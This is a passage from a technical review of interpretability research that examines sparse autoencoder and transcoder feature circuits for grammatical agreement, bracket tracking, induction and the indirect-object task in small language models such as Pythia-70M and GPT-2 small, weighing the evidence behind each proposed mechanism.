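The circuit for "The secretaries near the cars" shares over 85% of its features with the relative-clause circuit, and many of the features that respond to "that" also respond to prepositions such as "near". Pythia-70M processes two constructions that grammarians would analyze quite differently in more or less the same way, as a noun followed by a phrase, with the verb coming later.

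The circuits for simple agreement and for agreement within a relative clause are shorter. Features in the early layers detect the subject's number and feed into features that promote matching verbs. This all happens at the subject, because the verb comes next. Many of these number and verb features also appear in the longer circuits, but the overlap is smaller, partly because the simpler sentences have no phrase between the subject and the verb. Marks and colleagues also used node and edge thresholds twice as high for the two simpler types as for the other two, so some features may be missing from the simpler circuits only because they fell below the threshold.

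### Number trackers in Gemma-2-2B

For Gemma-2-2B, Marks and colleagues used SAEs from Gemma Scope, a publicly available set. Each dictionary had 16,384 features, and there was no dictionary for the embeddings. The results followed a similar pattern, but the numbers were much larger.

| | Pythia-70M | Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Nodes that account for most of the performance | About 100 | About 500 |
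| Neurons that account for half | About 1,500 | About 50,000 |
| Nodes in the annotated relative-clause circuit | 86 | 223 |
| Faithfulness of that circuit | 0.21 | 0.21 |

Gemma's circuit contains both pathways, as well as features that Marks and colleagues call noun phrase number trackers. In "The athletes that the manager likes", the noun phrase headed by "athletes" extends to "likes". A tracker for plural phrases is active from the head noun to the end of the phrase. It promotes plural verbs throughout, most strongly at the last token, where a verb should come next. One such feature, in the residual stream of layer 12, is active on the tokens of a plural noun phrase but not on a singular phrase inside it, so it should be inactive on "the manager" and active again afterwards.

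A tracker makes the subject's number available at many tokens, whereas the boundary pathway relays it through one. Attention has to supply the number again at each of these tokens. Marks and colleagues did not test whether the trackers get it from the subject or from the previous token.

The overlap between sentence types is also above 85% in Gemma, but the circuits are harder to compare than in Pythia. Marks and colleagues used a node threshold of 0.073 for relative clauses and 0.5 for prepositional phrases. Only one node before layer 13 passed the higher threshold, so they drew the prepositional-phrase circuit from layer 13 on, whereas the relative-clause circuit starts at layer 0.

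### How much of the behavior the circuit explains

Both annotated circuits have a faithfulness of 0.21, so nearly four-fifths of the model's gain from information about the subject depends on unlabelled nodes.

Marks and colleagues chose the size to keep the number of nodes to annotate manageable while staying above 0.2. The low score is compatible with two explanations. The missing nodes could be weaker versions of the ones they labelled, which would make the account incomplete but correct, or they could belong to a mechanism that the graph doesn't contain.

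The 86 nodes reach only 0.21, which is odd because fewer than 100 nodes supposedly account for most of the performance. That headline result is an average over four sentence types, two of which have nothing between subject and verb, and this probably explains part of the difference. Another part may come from skipping the first two layers in the tests, since some of the 86 nodes are in the embeddings and early layers. Either way, the headline result describes circuits in general and is not a score for the annotated one.

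The 86 nodes also include uninterpreted SAE errors. Marks and colleagues grouped these errors by their position in the graph and left an error ungrouped if its position was ambiguous. An error at "that" may therefore be grouped with the boundary features only because of its position. In their experience, errors accounted for less of the total effect when the SAEs were better, which suggests that further improvement would eventually resolve some of these nodes into features.

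The feature labels depend on human judgement. In a separate check on Pythia, people rated how interpretable a unit was on a scale from 0 to 100. The 30 features with the largest effects on relative-clause agreement averaged 62.3, compared with 52.8 for random features and 30.2 for the corresponding neurons, so even these features were not easy to interpret. Marks and colleagues noticed that raters often described the topic of a text and overlooked grammatical patterns such as plural nouns, which are what matter for agreement. The raters were machine learning researchers from an AI safety community, and a more varied group would probably have disagreed more.

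The pathways themselves are also in question, because a faithfulness test leaves all the connections between the circuit's nodes intact. The score would be the same if the arrows in the graph were wrong. Marks and colleagues inferred the two pathways from the estimated edges and the labels, and they did not block one pathway to measure the effect of the other alone. A direct test would set the features at "that" to their values from the plural prompt and leave everything at "athlete" unchanged. If the account is right, this should push the verb part of the way towards "do", because the direct pathway would still favor the singular.

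Solinsky and Pakhomov (2026), in *Encoding and Propagation of Grammatical Number in Large Language Models*, came close to such a test. They trained new SAEs for Pythia-70M, used Marks and colleagues' sentences, and patched individual features to measure the connections instead of relying on gradients alone. In sentences with an intervening clause or phrase, they found important features only at the subject, the token right after it, and the last token. One route went directly from the subject to the last token, and another passed through the token after the subject. They also warned that screening features by gradient can miss important ones, and that using a single pair of verbs can confound number with other differences.

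This is good evidence for a stop at "that", since it doesn't depend on one set of dictionaries. It is weaker evidence for boundary detection. Solinsky and Pakhomov selected features because their strength differed between singular and plural subjects, and did not test whether the features at "that" also respond to the start of a clause.

### What goes beyond the neuron account

Much of the circuit was predictable. A model that gets agreement right has to register the subject's number and favor a matching verb, so the features found for these steps mostly label what anyone would have expected. As Marks and colleagues note, Finlayson and colleagues had already found the division between cases where the subject and verb are adjacent and cases where they are separated.

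Overlap between two sets of neurons shows that the model uses some of the same components for two constructions. The feature circuits refine this finding by suggesting what the shared components do. Features for the start of a phrase appear to be used for both "that" and "near".

The best candidate for a new mechanism is the relay at "that". The neuron study measured effects layer by layer and did not examine whether information passes through an intermediate token. Some evidence for the relay doesn't depend on a dictionary. Ferrando and Costa-jussà's patching experiments in Gemma 2B showed information from the subject arriving at "that" in the middle layers. Gemma-2-2B's number trackers are another candidate, but the attribution graph is the only evidence for them.

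One of the neuron results doesn't quite fit with boundary detection. In GPT-2, a single adverb between subject and verb, as in "The kids gently admire", produced the pattern for separated words, even though an adverb opens neither a clause nor a prepositional phrase. Marks and colleagues used no sentences with adverbs. If the features at "that" also respond to "gently", a better label for them would be something like "a subject whose verb has not yet appeared". Otherwise, Pythia-70M would need some other way to carry the subject's number past an adverb, perhaps the direct pathway alone.

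## Tracing brackets, repeated text and names through a linear graph

The edges in the agreement graph were gradient estimates, and the graph did not show which attention heads carried the subject's number to the verb. In *Automatically Identifying Local and Global Circuits with Linear Computation Graphs*, Ge, Zhu and colleagues (2024) replaced parts of GPT-2 small so that, on any one prompt, the strength of each feature was a sum of contributions from earlier features. They also noted which heads those contributions passed through. They used this method on brackets, repeated text and the IOI task.

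Their dictionaries cover everything that writes to the residual stream: the token embeddings, the attention blocks and the MLP blocks. Each dictionary has 24,576 features, 32 times the number of coordinates in the residual stream. The attention blocks have ordinary SAEs, but the MLP blocks have transcoders.

### Transcoders

An SAE trained on an MLP block's output shows which features the block produced, but not how the block computed them. A feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function, so tracing it back through the block means accounting for all of them. Gradients are a simpler way to trace it, but they change from prompt to prompt.

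A transcoder imitates the whole block. It takes the block's input and learns to predict the block's output through a wide hidden layer in which only a few units are active at a time. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, define it as

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \mathrm{TC}(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

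where $x$ is the block's input, $z$ lists the feature strengths, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Training works as it does for an SAE, except that the target is the block's real output instead of its input. Each feature has an encoder vector, which determines how strongly an input activates it, and a decoder vector, which it adds to the output. An early feature $i$ contributes directly to a later feature $j$ at the same token by

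$$z_i\,(d_i \cdot e_j)$$

where $d_i$ is the decoder vector of $i$ and $e_j$ the encoder vector of $j$.

Only $z_i$ depends on the prompt. The dot product comes from the weights, so researchers can use it to find out what would activate a feature in general. Dunefsky and colleagues similarly compared the encoder vector of a feature in GPT-2 small's first MLP block with the embedding of every token. The best matches included "kowski" and "chenko", which suggests that the feature responds to Polish and similar surnames.

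This analysis is useful only if the transcoder imitates the block well. In a blind comparison on Pythia-410M, Dunefsky and colleagues judged 41 of 50 transcoder features interpretable, against 38 of 50 SAE features. Ge and colleagues report that their transcoders improved on ordinary SAEs in 8 of GPT-2 small's 12 layers.

Later results are less favorable to transcoders. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that published comparisons disagree on which of the two methods is better. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) argues that many transcoder features are "neurons in disguise". In its tests, transcoders distorted a model's predictions more than simplified blocks built from the model's own neurons did. The models it tested use a different type of MLP block from GPT-2 small, so the criticism may not apply to GPT-2 small. Even so, a transcoder feature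 may show nothing that a neuron could not have shown.

### Why the contributions add up

With transcoders in place of the MLP blocks, the remaining nonlinear steps are the ReLU in each dictionary, the rescaling of the residual stream before each block, and the attention weights.

On a single prompt, every feature is either active or inactive. Inactive features contribute nothing, so Ge and colleagues drop them, and for active features the ReLU passes its input through unchanged. They treat the rescaling factors and attention weights as constants, using the values from the actual run, much as Elhage and colleagues did for attention. What is left is linear:

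$$a_u = \sum_{v \to u} k_{v,u}\, a_v$$

Here $a_u$ is the strength of feature $u$, the sum runs over the earlier nodes that feed it, and each $k_{v,u}$ is a fixed number for this prompt.

The attribution of a node $v$ to an output $t$ is its strength times its gradient, $\mathrm{attr}_{v,t} = a_v\,\partial a_t/\partial a_v$. The output can be a logit or any feature inside the model. Ge and colleagues prove that

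$$a_t = \sum_{v \,\in\, \text{leaves}} \mathrm{attr}_{v,t}$$

where the leaves are the nodes with no inputs: embedding features, the code for the token's position, and SAE errors. The proof replaces each node with the sum of its inputs, and repeats this until only leaves remain.

For example, suppose the output is $2u$ and $u = 3p + e$, where $p$ is an embedding feature of strength 1 and $e$ is an SAE error of 0.5. Then $u$ is 3.5 and the output is 7, which is the sum of 6 from $p$ and 1 from $e$. The theorem holds for any part of the graph, so without the error the output is 6. A researcher can therefore calculate how much of the output a circuit accounts for without running the model again. The formula has no constant terms, so if the model has biases, they must count as extra leaves for the sum to be exact.

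The linear graph accounts exactly for each feature's strength on one prompt, but this exactness doesn't extend to interventions. If a feature receives +3 from one node and −1 from another, its strength is 2. Deleting the first node gives −1 in the linear graph, but in the model the ReLU sets the strength to 0. In the model, the deletion could also activate features that were inactive and change the attention weights.

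Ge and colleagues see an advantage in this, because backup heads can't take over in a fixed graph and confuse the result. But the graph doesn't predict what an ablation would do. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built similar graphs for larger models and treated them as hypotheses to test by perturbing the real models. In one test, the graph's estimate of one feature's influence on another had a correlation of 0.72 with the effect of ablating the first feature. Mismatches between their linear model and the original grew considerably over successive layers.

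Another difference is that Ameisen and colleagues keep SAE errors in the graph as unexplained nodes, while Ge and colleagues remove them. These errors are substantial in GPT-2 small, where the transcoders leave 6% to 27% of the variance unexplained, depending on the layer, and the attention SAEs leave 8% to 31%. A circuit that passes through many layers is more exposed to these errors than a short one near the start of the model.

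### Pruning during the backward pass

The full graph has far too many nodes to read. Applying a threshold to the finished attributions, as Marks and colleagues did, can keep a node whose score comes from paths that the pruning deletes. Suppose the threshold is 0.1 and an early feature feeds 20 later features, each of which adds 0.05 to the output. The early feature's attribution could be as high as 1, so it would stay, but every feature linking it to the output would be removed.

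Ge and colleagues' hierarchical attribution makes the decision during the backward pass:

1. Start at the output with a gradient of 1 and work back towards the embeddings.
2. At each node, add up the gradient that arrives from the later nodes it feeds, and multiply it by the node's strength.
3. If the result is below the threshold, set the node's gradient to zero, so that none of it reaches earlier nodes.
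4. Keep the nodes that still have a gradient at the end.

In the example, the 20 weak features would be removed first, leaving the early feature with no attribution. Ge and colleagues compared the two methods on 20 IOI prompts at 30 thresholds. For a given number of nodes, the hierarchical circuits consistently recovered more of the model's score.

Their pseudo-code compares the signed attribution with a positive threshold, so it discards any node whose overall effect on the output is negative. A circuit for the right name can't contain counterparts of Wang and colleagues' negative name-mover heads, and could score higher than the full model as a result. The method is suited to finding the parts that support an answer rather than everything that influences it.

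### Splitting an attention score into pairs of features

A graph with fixed attention weights shows what an attention head copied, but not why it attended to that token. Ameisen and colleagues give the example "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "Sally". Their graph showed that the model predicted "Sally" because "Sally" appeared earlier, but did not show the match between the two occurrences of "Aunt".

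Ge and colleagues therefore return to the important heads after tracing the graph and take apart their attention scores, the raw values that the model converts into attention weights. A head's score from token $i$ to token $j$ multiplies the two residual streams, with the head's query and key matrices in between. Writing each stream as a sum of features turns the score into a sum over pairs:

$$x_i W_Q W_K^{\top} x_j^{\top} \;\approx\; \sum_m \sum_n f_m(x_i)\, f_n(x_j)\,\big(v_m W_Q W_K^{\top} v_n^{\top}\big)$$

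Here $f_m(x_i)$ is the strength of feature $m$ at the current token, $f_n(x_j)$ is the strength of feature $n$ at the earlier one, and $v_m$ and $v_n$ are their directions. The last factor comes from the weights and measures how well the two features match in this head. If their strengths are 2 and 3 and the match is 0.5, the pair adds 3 to the score. *Extracting Rule-based Descriptions of Attention Features in Transformers* (2025) later used such feature interactions to derive readable rules for what a head does.

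The formula is approximate because it leaves out SAE errors and biases. *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?* (2026) writes out the bias terms, in which a feature at one token combines with a constant at the other. These terms can matter because a constant on the query side can make a head attend to a type of token regardless of the current token.

Even the complete sum explains only one score at a time. The attention weight at a token also depends on the scores of all the other tokens, because the weights must sum to one. In *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions*, Kamath, Ameisen and colleagues (2025) used the same expansion with the bias and error terms included, but they had no automatic way to find which inhibitory effects kept a head from attending elsewhere.

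### Brackets: a tally that fades

The first SAE on an attention block with an interesting bracket feature is the one in layer 1, counting from 0. It has one feature that is active inside square brackets and another that is active inside round ones. Both become stronger when the nesting gets deeper. Ge and colleagues traced the inputs of the square-bracket feature on texts that follow the template

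0 0 [1 1 1 [2] 3] 4

where the digits stand for ordinary tokens. One bracket is open at each "1", two are open at "2", one is open again at "3", and none is open at "4".

The main input to the in-bracket feature is a layer-0 transcoder feature that responds to "[". Its contribution was 104.1% of the in-bracket feature's final strength at "1", 102.6% at "2" and 314.2% at "3".

A share can exceed 100% when the other inputs add up to a negative number. If opening brackets contribute 10.4 and everything else contributes −0.4, the final strength is 10 and the brackets' share is 104%. At "3", the opening brackets' share was about 314%, so everything else contributed about −214%. The text between "2" and "3" contains a closing bracket, and Ge and colleagues found that a "]" feature was the main source of suppression. A smaller final strength also raises the share, so the opening brackets don't necessarily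 contribute more at "3" than at "2".

Both signals travel mostly through head 1 in layer 1 (head 1.1). It carried 83.8% of the opening brackets' contribution on average, and the rest must have come through the layer's other heads. Head 1.1 attends to "[" and "]" regardless of the current token, mainly because of a constant bias that matches the two bracket features. It pushes the in-bracket feature up when it attends to "[" and down when it attends to "]", so the result works like a tally of open brackets.

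The count is only approximate. Tokens just after a "[" attend to it strongly and later tokens attend to it less, so a nearby bracket affects the feature more than a distant one. Ge and colleagues compare the feature to a finite state automaton, a device that switches between a fixed set of states, here one for each nesting depth. An ideal automaton would stay in the same state until the next bracket, but this feature weakens in between. In a long bracketed passage, it could become too weak to signal clearly that a bracket is still open.

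By the three-way test, this mechanism is new for an ordinary language model, because no earlier account had explained how such a model represents open brackets. It resembles the mechanism in the toy model, where an early head averaged over parentheses to find the proportion that were open. The account also shows that the two kinds of bracket have opposite effects, whereas head 1.1's attention pattern would show only that the head attends to both.

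The circuit is short, and the layer-0 transcoder is the most accurate of the twelve, so SAE errors are less of a concern here than elsewhere. A bigger gap is that the circuit explains what activates the in-bracket feature, but not whether the model uses this feature to close a bracket. *Failure by Interference* found many heads and neurons that promote brackets, so head 1.1 may be a small part of the mechanism. Researchers could test the head's role without any dictionary by ablating it, or by swapping its output between texts with open and closed brackets, and measuring the score of "]". Researchers have since traced a bracket circuit in a model trained to have mostly zero weights, but that does not test the circuit described here.

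### Repeated text: from "Web" to "M"

To study induction, Ge and colleagues used one sentence: "Video in WebM support: Your browser doesn't support HTML5 video in WebM." The model splits "WebM" into "Web" and "M". At the second "Web", a feature in an attention SAE activates and promotes "M" as the next token. Across texts, this feature promotes single capital letters that have already appeared.

Most of its strength comes from features at the first "M". One feature for "M" in the layer-0 transcoder contributes 35.0%, and seven others contribute another 33.0%. Some of the seven also respond to "M", and others respond to any single capital letter. Most of these contributions pass through head 5.1, which Ge and colleagues identify as an induction head.

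Splitting head 5.1's attention score into feature pairs helps explain why it attends to the first "M". In the top pairs, a "Web" feature at the current token matches a feature at "M" that indicates the previous token was "Web". Head 2.2, one of the previous-token heads in the name circuit, writes the feature at "M". It attends to the previous token largely because of a group of layer-0 attention features that gather information about position.

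Elhage and colleagues had described this chain three years earlier, except for the source of the position information. Removing the "previous token was Web" features should make head 5.1 attend less to "M", but the head-level account also predicts this. The new result mostly relabels the earlier one. It adds that head 5.1 copies the category "single capital letter" along with the letter itself, and that certain features provide the position information for head 2.2. The evidence for both additions is attributions for one sentence.

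Kamath and colleagues later found that the simple matching rule does not fully explain how Claude 3.5 Haiku repeats "Aunt Sally". Some of the heads that attend to "Sally" respond to a feature for names of aunts and uncles, as well as to a record that the previous token was "Aunt". When the researchers weakened this feature in the keys of selected heads, roughly 3–10% of the model's total, without changing what those heads copy, the model stopped repeating "Sally" and predicted generic names for aunts. The meaning of the earlier word can therefore contribute to induction. The WebM analysis had not shown this, though it supplied the tool for doing so.

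### Names: the same heads with different features

The IOI analysis compares one S-first sentence, "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", with its IO-first counterpart.

Ge and colleagues pruned the graph for each sentence by hierarchical attribution and then looked up which heads the remaining features pass through.

| Features | Heads | Matching class in the head-level circuit | Heads that Wang and colleagues also put in this class |
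|---|---|---|---|
| Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9 | Name-mover | 9.6, 9.9 |
| Association | 7.3, 7.6, 8.10 | S-inhibition | 7.3, 8.10 |
| Induction | 5.5, 6.9 | Induction | 5.5, 6.9 |
| Preceding | 2.2, 3.2, 4.1 | Previous-token | 2.2 |

Seven of the ten heads already appear in the earlier circuit with the same role, so this part of the result is a relabelling. The agreement still supports the method, because path patching and feature attribution are quite different ways of finding heads.

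The features themselves are more interesting. Both sentences use the same heads, but the heads pass on different information.

| Token | S-first ("John and Mary") | IO-first ("Mary and John") |
|---|---|---|
| First "Mary" | Consecutive entity: a name that comes right after "and" | Center entity: the first mention of a name that seems important |
| Token after the first "John" | "and" | "went", with a feature for a pair of names joined by "and" earlier in the text |
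| Second "John" | Induction feature: "and" came after "John" | Induction feature: a joined pair came before the token that followed "John" |
| Final "to" | Association feature that looks for a consecutive entity | Association feature that looks for a center entity |
| Result | Name-movers attend to "Mary" and copy it | Name-movers attend to "Mary" and copy it |

This suggests how the induction heads at the second "John" help the model avoid repeating that name, which Wang and colleagues had left open. In the feature account, these heads detect whether the token after the first "John" is "and" or a token that follows the whole pair of names. If it is "and", "John" came first and the answer is the name after "and". Otherwise, the answer is the name before "and". That would be the positional signal, so the model would not need to measure the distance between the two mentions of "John".

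When the model reads "Mary and John", it processes "Mary" before it reaches "and", so its activations at "Mary" can encode that the name is new and seems important, but not that it belongs to a pair. Ge and colleagues point out that another important name earlier in the text would then be a second candidate for the answer. This implies that an extra name at the start should interfere more with IO-first prompts than with S-first ones.

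Ge and colleagues' glossary lists several features with the same role in both circuits, including those for the individual names and for "the previous token was John", so their description of the features as "completely different" is too strong. The circuits differ in the features that identify the answer and determine what the name-movers attend to.

They also call their interpretation non-rigorous, and one step especially needs more support. They say the repeated "John" in the IO-first sentence suppresses the association feature that would otherwise look for a consecutive entity. The graph contains only active features, so it can't show directly what kept this one inactive. Ameisen and colleagues describe the same limitation in their own graphs and suggest comparing prompts where the feature fires with prompts where it doesn't. The S-first sentence allows such a comparison, but with only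 one pair, other differences between the sentences could explain the change.

If the account is right, it refines the head account by specifying what known heads send to each other, without adding a new route. Unlike the head account, it also predicts that changing "and" should disrupt the positional signal even if the names stay where they are. Ge and colleagues did not intervene to test this, but Kissane and colleagues did in separate work on "and".

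Better evidence that the two name orders differ comes from a method that doesn't use SAEs. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) decompose a head's query–key matrix into pairs of directions and list what each earlier part of the model writes along them. They then remove the most influential contributions until the head no longer attends strongly to the chosen token. The removed contributions are the signals that caused the attention. Repeating this for earlier heads gives a circuit for that one prompt.

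Franco and colleagues traced IOI prompts with 15 different wordings and both name orders. GPT-2 small's circuits separated cleanly into two groups by name order, with no clear subgroups for wording. Many signals were the same in both groups, but those received by name-mover head 9.9 were very different. In the S-first prompt "Then, Jack and Kelly went to the garden. Jack gave a basketball to", four heads mark "Kelly" with a signal for the second item in a parallel pair. Head 8.6, one of Wang and colleagues' S-inhibition heads, writes a matching signal at the final "to", and head 9.9 then attends to "Kelly". The parallel-pair signal is very close to the consecutive entity feature.

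For IO-first prompts, the signals were vaguer and concerned parallel or repeated structures in general. None clearly corresponds to a center entity, so this half of the feature account has less support. A language model wrote the labels in both cases, and Franco and colleagues regard them as suggestive. In Pythia-160M, the circuits grouped by wording more than by name order, so the split that Ge and colleagues noticed may be specific to GPT-2 small.

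## Testing what the positional signal in IOI contains

Ge and colleagues inferred the role of "and" from graphs of two sentences. Kissane and colleagues independently reached a similar hypothesis with different SAEs, also in GPT-2 small. They then tested it by patching whole attention outputs, without using any features. Poor SAEs could therefore have led them to a wrong hypothesis, but could not have affected the test results.

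### What the original prompts could not separate

In "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the bag to", the model could represent several facts at the second "John". The name last appeared eight tokens earlier, it was the first of the two names, and it came before "and". Swapping the names in the opening to "Mary and John" changes all of these facts at once, since "John" then last appeared six tokens earlier, was the second name, and came after "and". The swap therefore can't show which of them the model uses.

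Wang and colleagues expected the positional signal to encode the distance between the two mentions of "John". Their test with longer openings kept that distance the same, so it gave evidence against absolute position but didn't test their hypothesis. All 15 of their sentence templates joined the names with "and", so their data could not show whether "and" mattered.

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023), a study of misleading results from patching, describes the signal in terms of the order of the names. On this reading, the S-inhibition heads steer attention away from the first or second name, depending on which one the sentence repeats later.

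### Where the SAEs kept the task information

An SAE can reconstruct activations well on ordinary text and still lose information that a particular task needs. Kissane and colleagues therefore replaced the output of one attention layer at a time with its SAE reconstruction and reran the IOI prompts.

The logit difference stayed about the same in layers 1 to 6 and fell noticeably in layers 0, 7 and 8. It rose in the last three layers, but the model's predictions across all tokens also shifted a lot, so those SAEs were probably damaging the model's performance too. The researchers suspect that those SAEs lack features for the negative name-mover heads, which normally lower the score of the correct name.

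The SAEs' scores on ordinary text were a poor guide to these results. The layer 0 SAE preserved 99% of the layer's normal benefit but failed on the name task, while the layer 1 SAE preserved only 78% and did fine.

The researchers also replaced layers in groups, based on the head classes of Wang and colleagues. The SAEs were good enough to use for the layers with previous-token and induction heads, but not for layer 0 or the layers with S-inhibition and name-mover heads. The researchers therefore could not build a feature circuit from the names to the answer. They suggest an explanation that they did not test. The middle layers may use general features, such as one for any repeated word, while the late layers need a separate feature for each name. An SAE might not learn the name features because any one name would appear rarely in its training data.

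Ge and colleagues traced a graph through the late layers using their own SAEs. Running the same check on those SAEs would help show how much to trust the late steps of their account.

### Three features for a repeated name

Layer 5 contains most of the induction heads in the name circuit, and its SAE had preserved the logit difference. Kissane and colleagues rewrote the layer's output at the second "John" as a sum of features plus the SAE error. They then set one feature at a time to zero and measured the change in the logit difference.

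Across 100 prompts, hundreds of features were active at this token at least once. Only three of them lowered the average logit difference by more than 0.2 when removed, and removing the SAE error had a minor effect by comparison. The same three features stood out in a path patching experiment that isolated what the S-inhibition heads copy from the second "John".

The researchers then looked at the texts that activated each feature most strongly:

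- Two features matter mainly on S-first prompts. They fire on a repeated word that earlier came before "and", like "John" in "John and Mary".
- One feature matters mainly on IO-first prompts. It fires on a repeated word that earlier came after "and", like "John" in "Mary and John".

The most influential features in layers 3 and 6 also depended on "and", although the researchers had not searched for this property. Both layer-6 features fire on repeated words that earlier came before "and". The layer-3 feature also responds to "or".

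These labels are based on a quick look at examples, and the one for layer 3 is probably wrong. Kissane and colleagues describe that feature as firing on a repeated word that had earlier appeared before "and" or "or". In nearly all of their examples, the word comes after the conjunction, as in "and Dagger" or "and Flores". The model's architecture is further evidence against the label. Layer 3 contains a duplicate-token head, which attends from the second "John" to the first. Activations at a token depend only on that token and the ones before it, so those at the first "John" can contain information about an earlier "and" but not about a later one. If the feature comes from this head, it can only indicate that the name came after "and".

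An induction head doesn't have this limitation, because it attends to the token after the first "John". That token is "and" in an S-first prompt. In an IO-first prompt it is "went", and by then the model has read both names.

### One head, one attention pattern, two messages

The researchers trained each SAE on the outputs of all the heads in a layer, placed end to end in one long vector. Every feature direction therefore splits into slices, one per head, and the length of a slice indicates how much that head writes the feature. For feature $i$ and head $k$, the share is

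$$h_{i,k} = \frac{\lVert d_{i,k} \rVert}{\sum_j \lVert d_{i,j} \rVert}$$

where $d_{i,k}$ is the slice of the feature's direction that belongs to head $k$. If a direction had slices of length 6, 1 and 1 in a layer with three heads, the first head's share would be 75%.

By this measure, all three features come mainly from induction head 5.5. In both name orders, the head attends from the second "John" to the token after the first "John". This attention pattern looks like ordinary induction in both cases and doesn't show that the head's output differs between them.

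Ge and colleagues found that in their S-first sentence, the induction feature at the second "John" raises the score of "and" as the next token, which helps to explain the difference. An induction head would do this in any text, since "and" followed the first "John". The prediction is wrong here, but later heads can use it as a signal that "John" was the first name of a pair. Head 5.5 may therefore be performing ordinary induction, while the S-inhibition heads use its output for another purpose.

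### Two tests without features

If the signal depends on which side of "and" the name was on, changing "and" should disrupt it, while changing the names and their positions should not. Kissane and colleagues tested both predictions by patching:

1. Run an altered prompt and save the full attention outputs of layers 5 and 6 at the second "John". These are the two layers that contain the circuit's induction heads.
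2. Run the original prompt with the saved outputs in place of its own.
3. Compare the logit difference with that of an unmodified run and with that of a run where these outputs are zero.

The result is a share of the logit difference recovered,

$$R = \frac{m(\text{patched}) - m(\text{zero})}{m(\text{original}) - m(\text{zero})}$$

where $m$ is the average logit difference. Suppose the original prompts score 3.5 and zeroing the outputs reduces this to 1.5. A patch that leaves the score at 3.3 then recovers 90%.

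One altered prompt used random new names, added text such as "It was a nice day" at the start, and added more text between the two mentions of the repeated name. The repeated name stayed on the same side of "and". The other altered prompt only replaced "and" with "alongside". For each altered prompt, the table shows which explanations predict that the signal will survive.

| What the signal might contain | New names, start and spacing | "And" becomes "alongside" |
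|---|---|---|
| The repeated name itself | Lost | Survives |
| The absolute position of its first mention | Lost | Survives |
| The distance between its two mentions | Lost | Survives |
| Whether it was the first or second name | Survives | Survives |
| Whether it came before or after "and" | Survives | Lost |
| **Measured recovery** | **93%** | **43%** |

The 93% result is strong evidence against distance, the explanation Wang and colleagues favored. It also shows that the outputs of these two layers carry little information about the name itself that affects the answer. It is not evidence for "and" over name order, because the altered prompts preserved both.

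The 43% result tests whether the signal contains only name order. In "John alongside Mary", "John" is still the first name and every token keeps its position, so a signal that contained only the order should have been unaffected, but more than half of the recoverable logit difference disappeared.

Some of the remaining 43% may reflect a general signal for repetition that has nothing to do with order. The patched output still comes from a repeated name, so it probably still indicates that the name is a repeat, whereas zero ablation removes that information too. A better baseline would be a patch from a prompt with the two names swapped, which would keep the repetition and reverse the order.

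The patch also mixes two prompts. The output at the second "John" comes from a sentence with "alongside", while the activations at "Mary" come from one with "and". If the model marks "Mary" as a name after "and" and then searches for a name after "alongside", the search could fail even though each step works in its own sentence. The experiment therefore shows that the signal depends on the linking word, but not that GPT-2 small does poorly on sentences that use another word, since the model may handle those in a different way.

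#### Other words in place of "and"

Kissane and colleagues repeated the test with five more replacements, each a single token.

| Replacement for "and" | Logit difference recovered |
|---|---|
| plus | 68% |
| with | 47% |
| alongside | 44% |
| comma | 35% |
| besides | 33% |
| including | 29% |

The average is 42%, so "alongside" was a typical choice. "Plus", perhaps the closest to "and" in meaning, preserved the most. This suggests that the signal concerns two items joined as equals and that "and" is its clearest marker, although six words are too few to show a trend. Testing "or" would be informative because the layer-3 feature responds to it. If "or" preserved most of the logit difference, "member of a joined pair" would be a better label than "before or after 'and'".

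The result is a refinement under the three-way test, because the heads and their connections were already known and the features suggested what passes between them. The feature-based account also makes a prediction that the distance account does not, and that prediction held. Wang and colleagues already had the patching tools to run both experiments in 2022, but the idea of changing "and" came from the SAE features.

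The tests cover only the attention outputs of layers 5 and 6. The duplicate-token heads in layers 0 and 3 also send a positional signal to the S-inhibition heads, but the outputs of these duplicate-token heads kept their original values in every run. The layer-3 feature suggests that part of this signal also depends on "and", but the researchers did not report the equivalent patch for layers 0 and 3.

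### How the S-inhibition heads use the signal

The S-inhibition heads copy the signal to the final "to", where it becomes part of the name-movers' queries. Wang and colleagues named the S-inhibition heads for their apparent effect of reducing attention to the repeated name. But attention weights sum to one, so a lower weight on one name can also result from a higher score on the other. Suppose a head divides its attention equally between "John" and "Mary". Lowering John's score by 1 and raising Mary's score by 1 both produce the same attention pattern, with 27% on John and 73% on Mary.

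To tell the two apart, Kissane and colleagues examined the raw score along one path, from the layer-5 attention output through S-inhibition head 8.6 to the query of name-mover head 9.9. The contribution of this path to the score for an earlier token is

$$x_{\text{attn}}\, W_{OV}^{8.6}\, W_{QK}^{9.9}\, x_{\text{resid}}^{\top}$$

where $x_{\text{attn}}$ is the layer-5 output at the second "John", and $x_{\text{resid}}$ is the residual stream at the earlier token when it reaches head 9.9. $W_{OV}^{8.6}$ describes what head 8.6 copies, and $W_{QK}^{9.9}$ describes how head 9.9 matches queries to keys. Writing both activations as sums of features turns the score into a sum over pairs of features, as in the method of Ge and colleagues. The middle of the path consists only of weights, so the calculation doesn't need the poor SAEs for layers 7 and 8.

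The researchers applied this to the score from the final "to" to the second name in the opening clause, the one after "and". Four layer-5 features contributed most on the query side. Three were the features from the ablation experiment, and the fourth was another feature for a repeated name that came after "and". The fourth had not met the 0.2 threshold, which shows that removing features one at a time can miss some that take part. Two residual stream features contributed most on the key side, and both appear to fire on names after "and".

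The sign of their contribution depends on the name order.

| | S-first ("John and Mary") | IO-first ("Mary and John") |
|---|---|---|
| Features at the second "John" | Repeated name that came before "and" | Repeated name that came after "and" |
| Name after "and" | "Mary", the right answer | "John", the wrong answer |
| Effect on attention to that name | Raises it | Lowers it |

On S-first prompts, head 8.6 directly raises attention to the answer. On IO-first prompts, it lowers attention to S, as the name "S-inhibition head" suggests. In both cases the signal acts on the name after "and", which the model can easily mark because it has already processed the conjunction.

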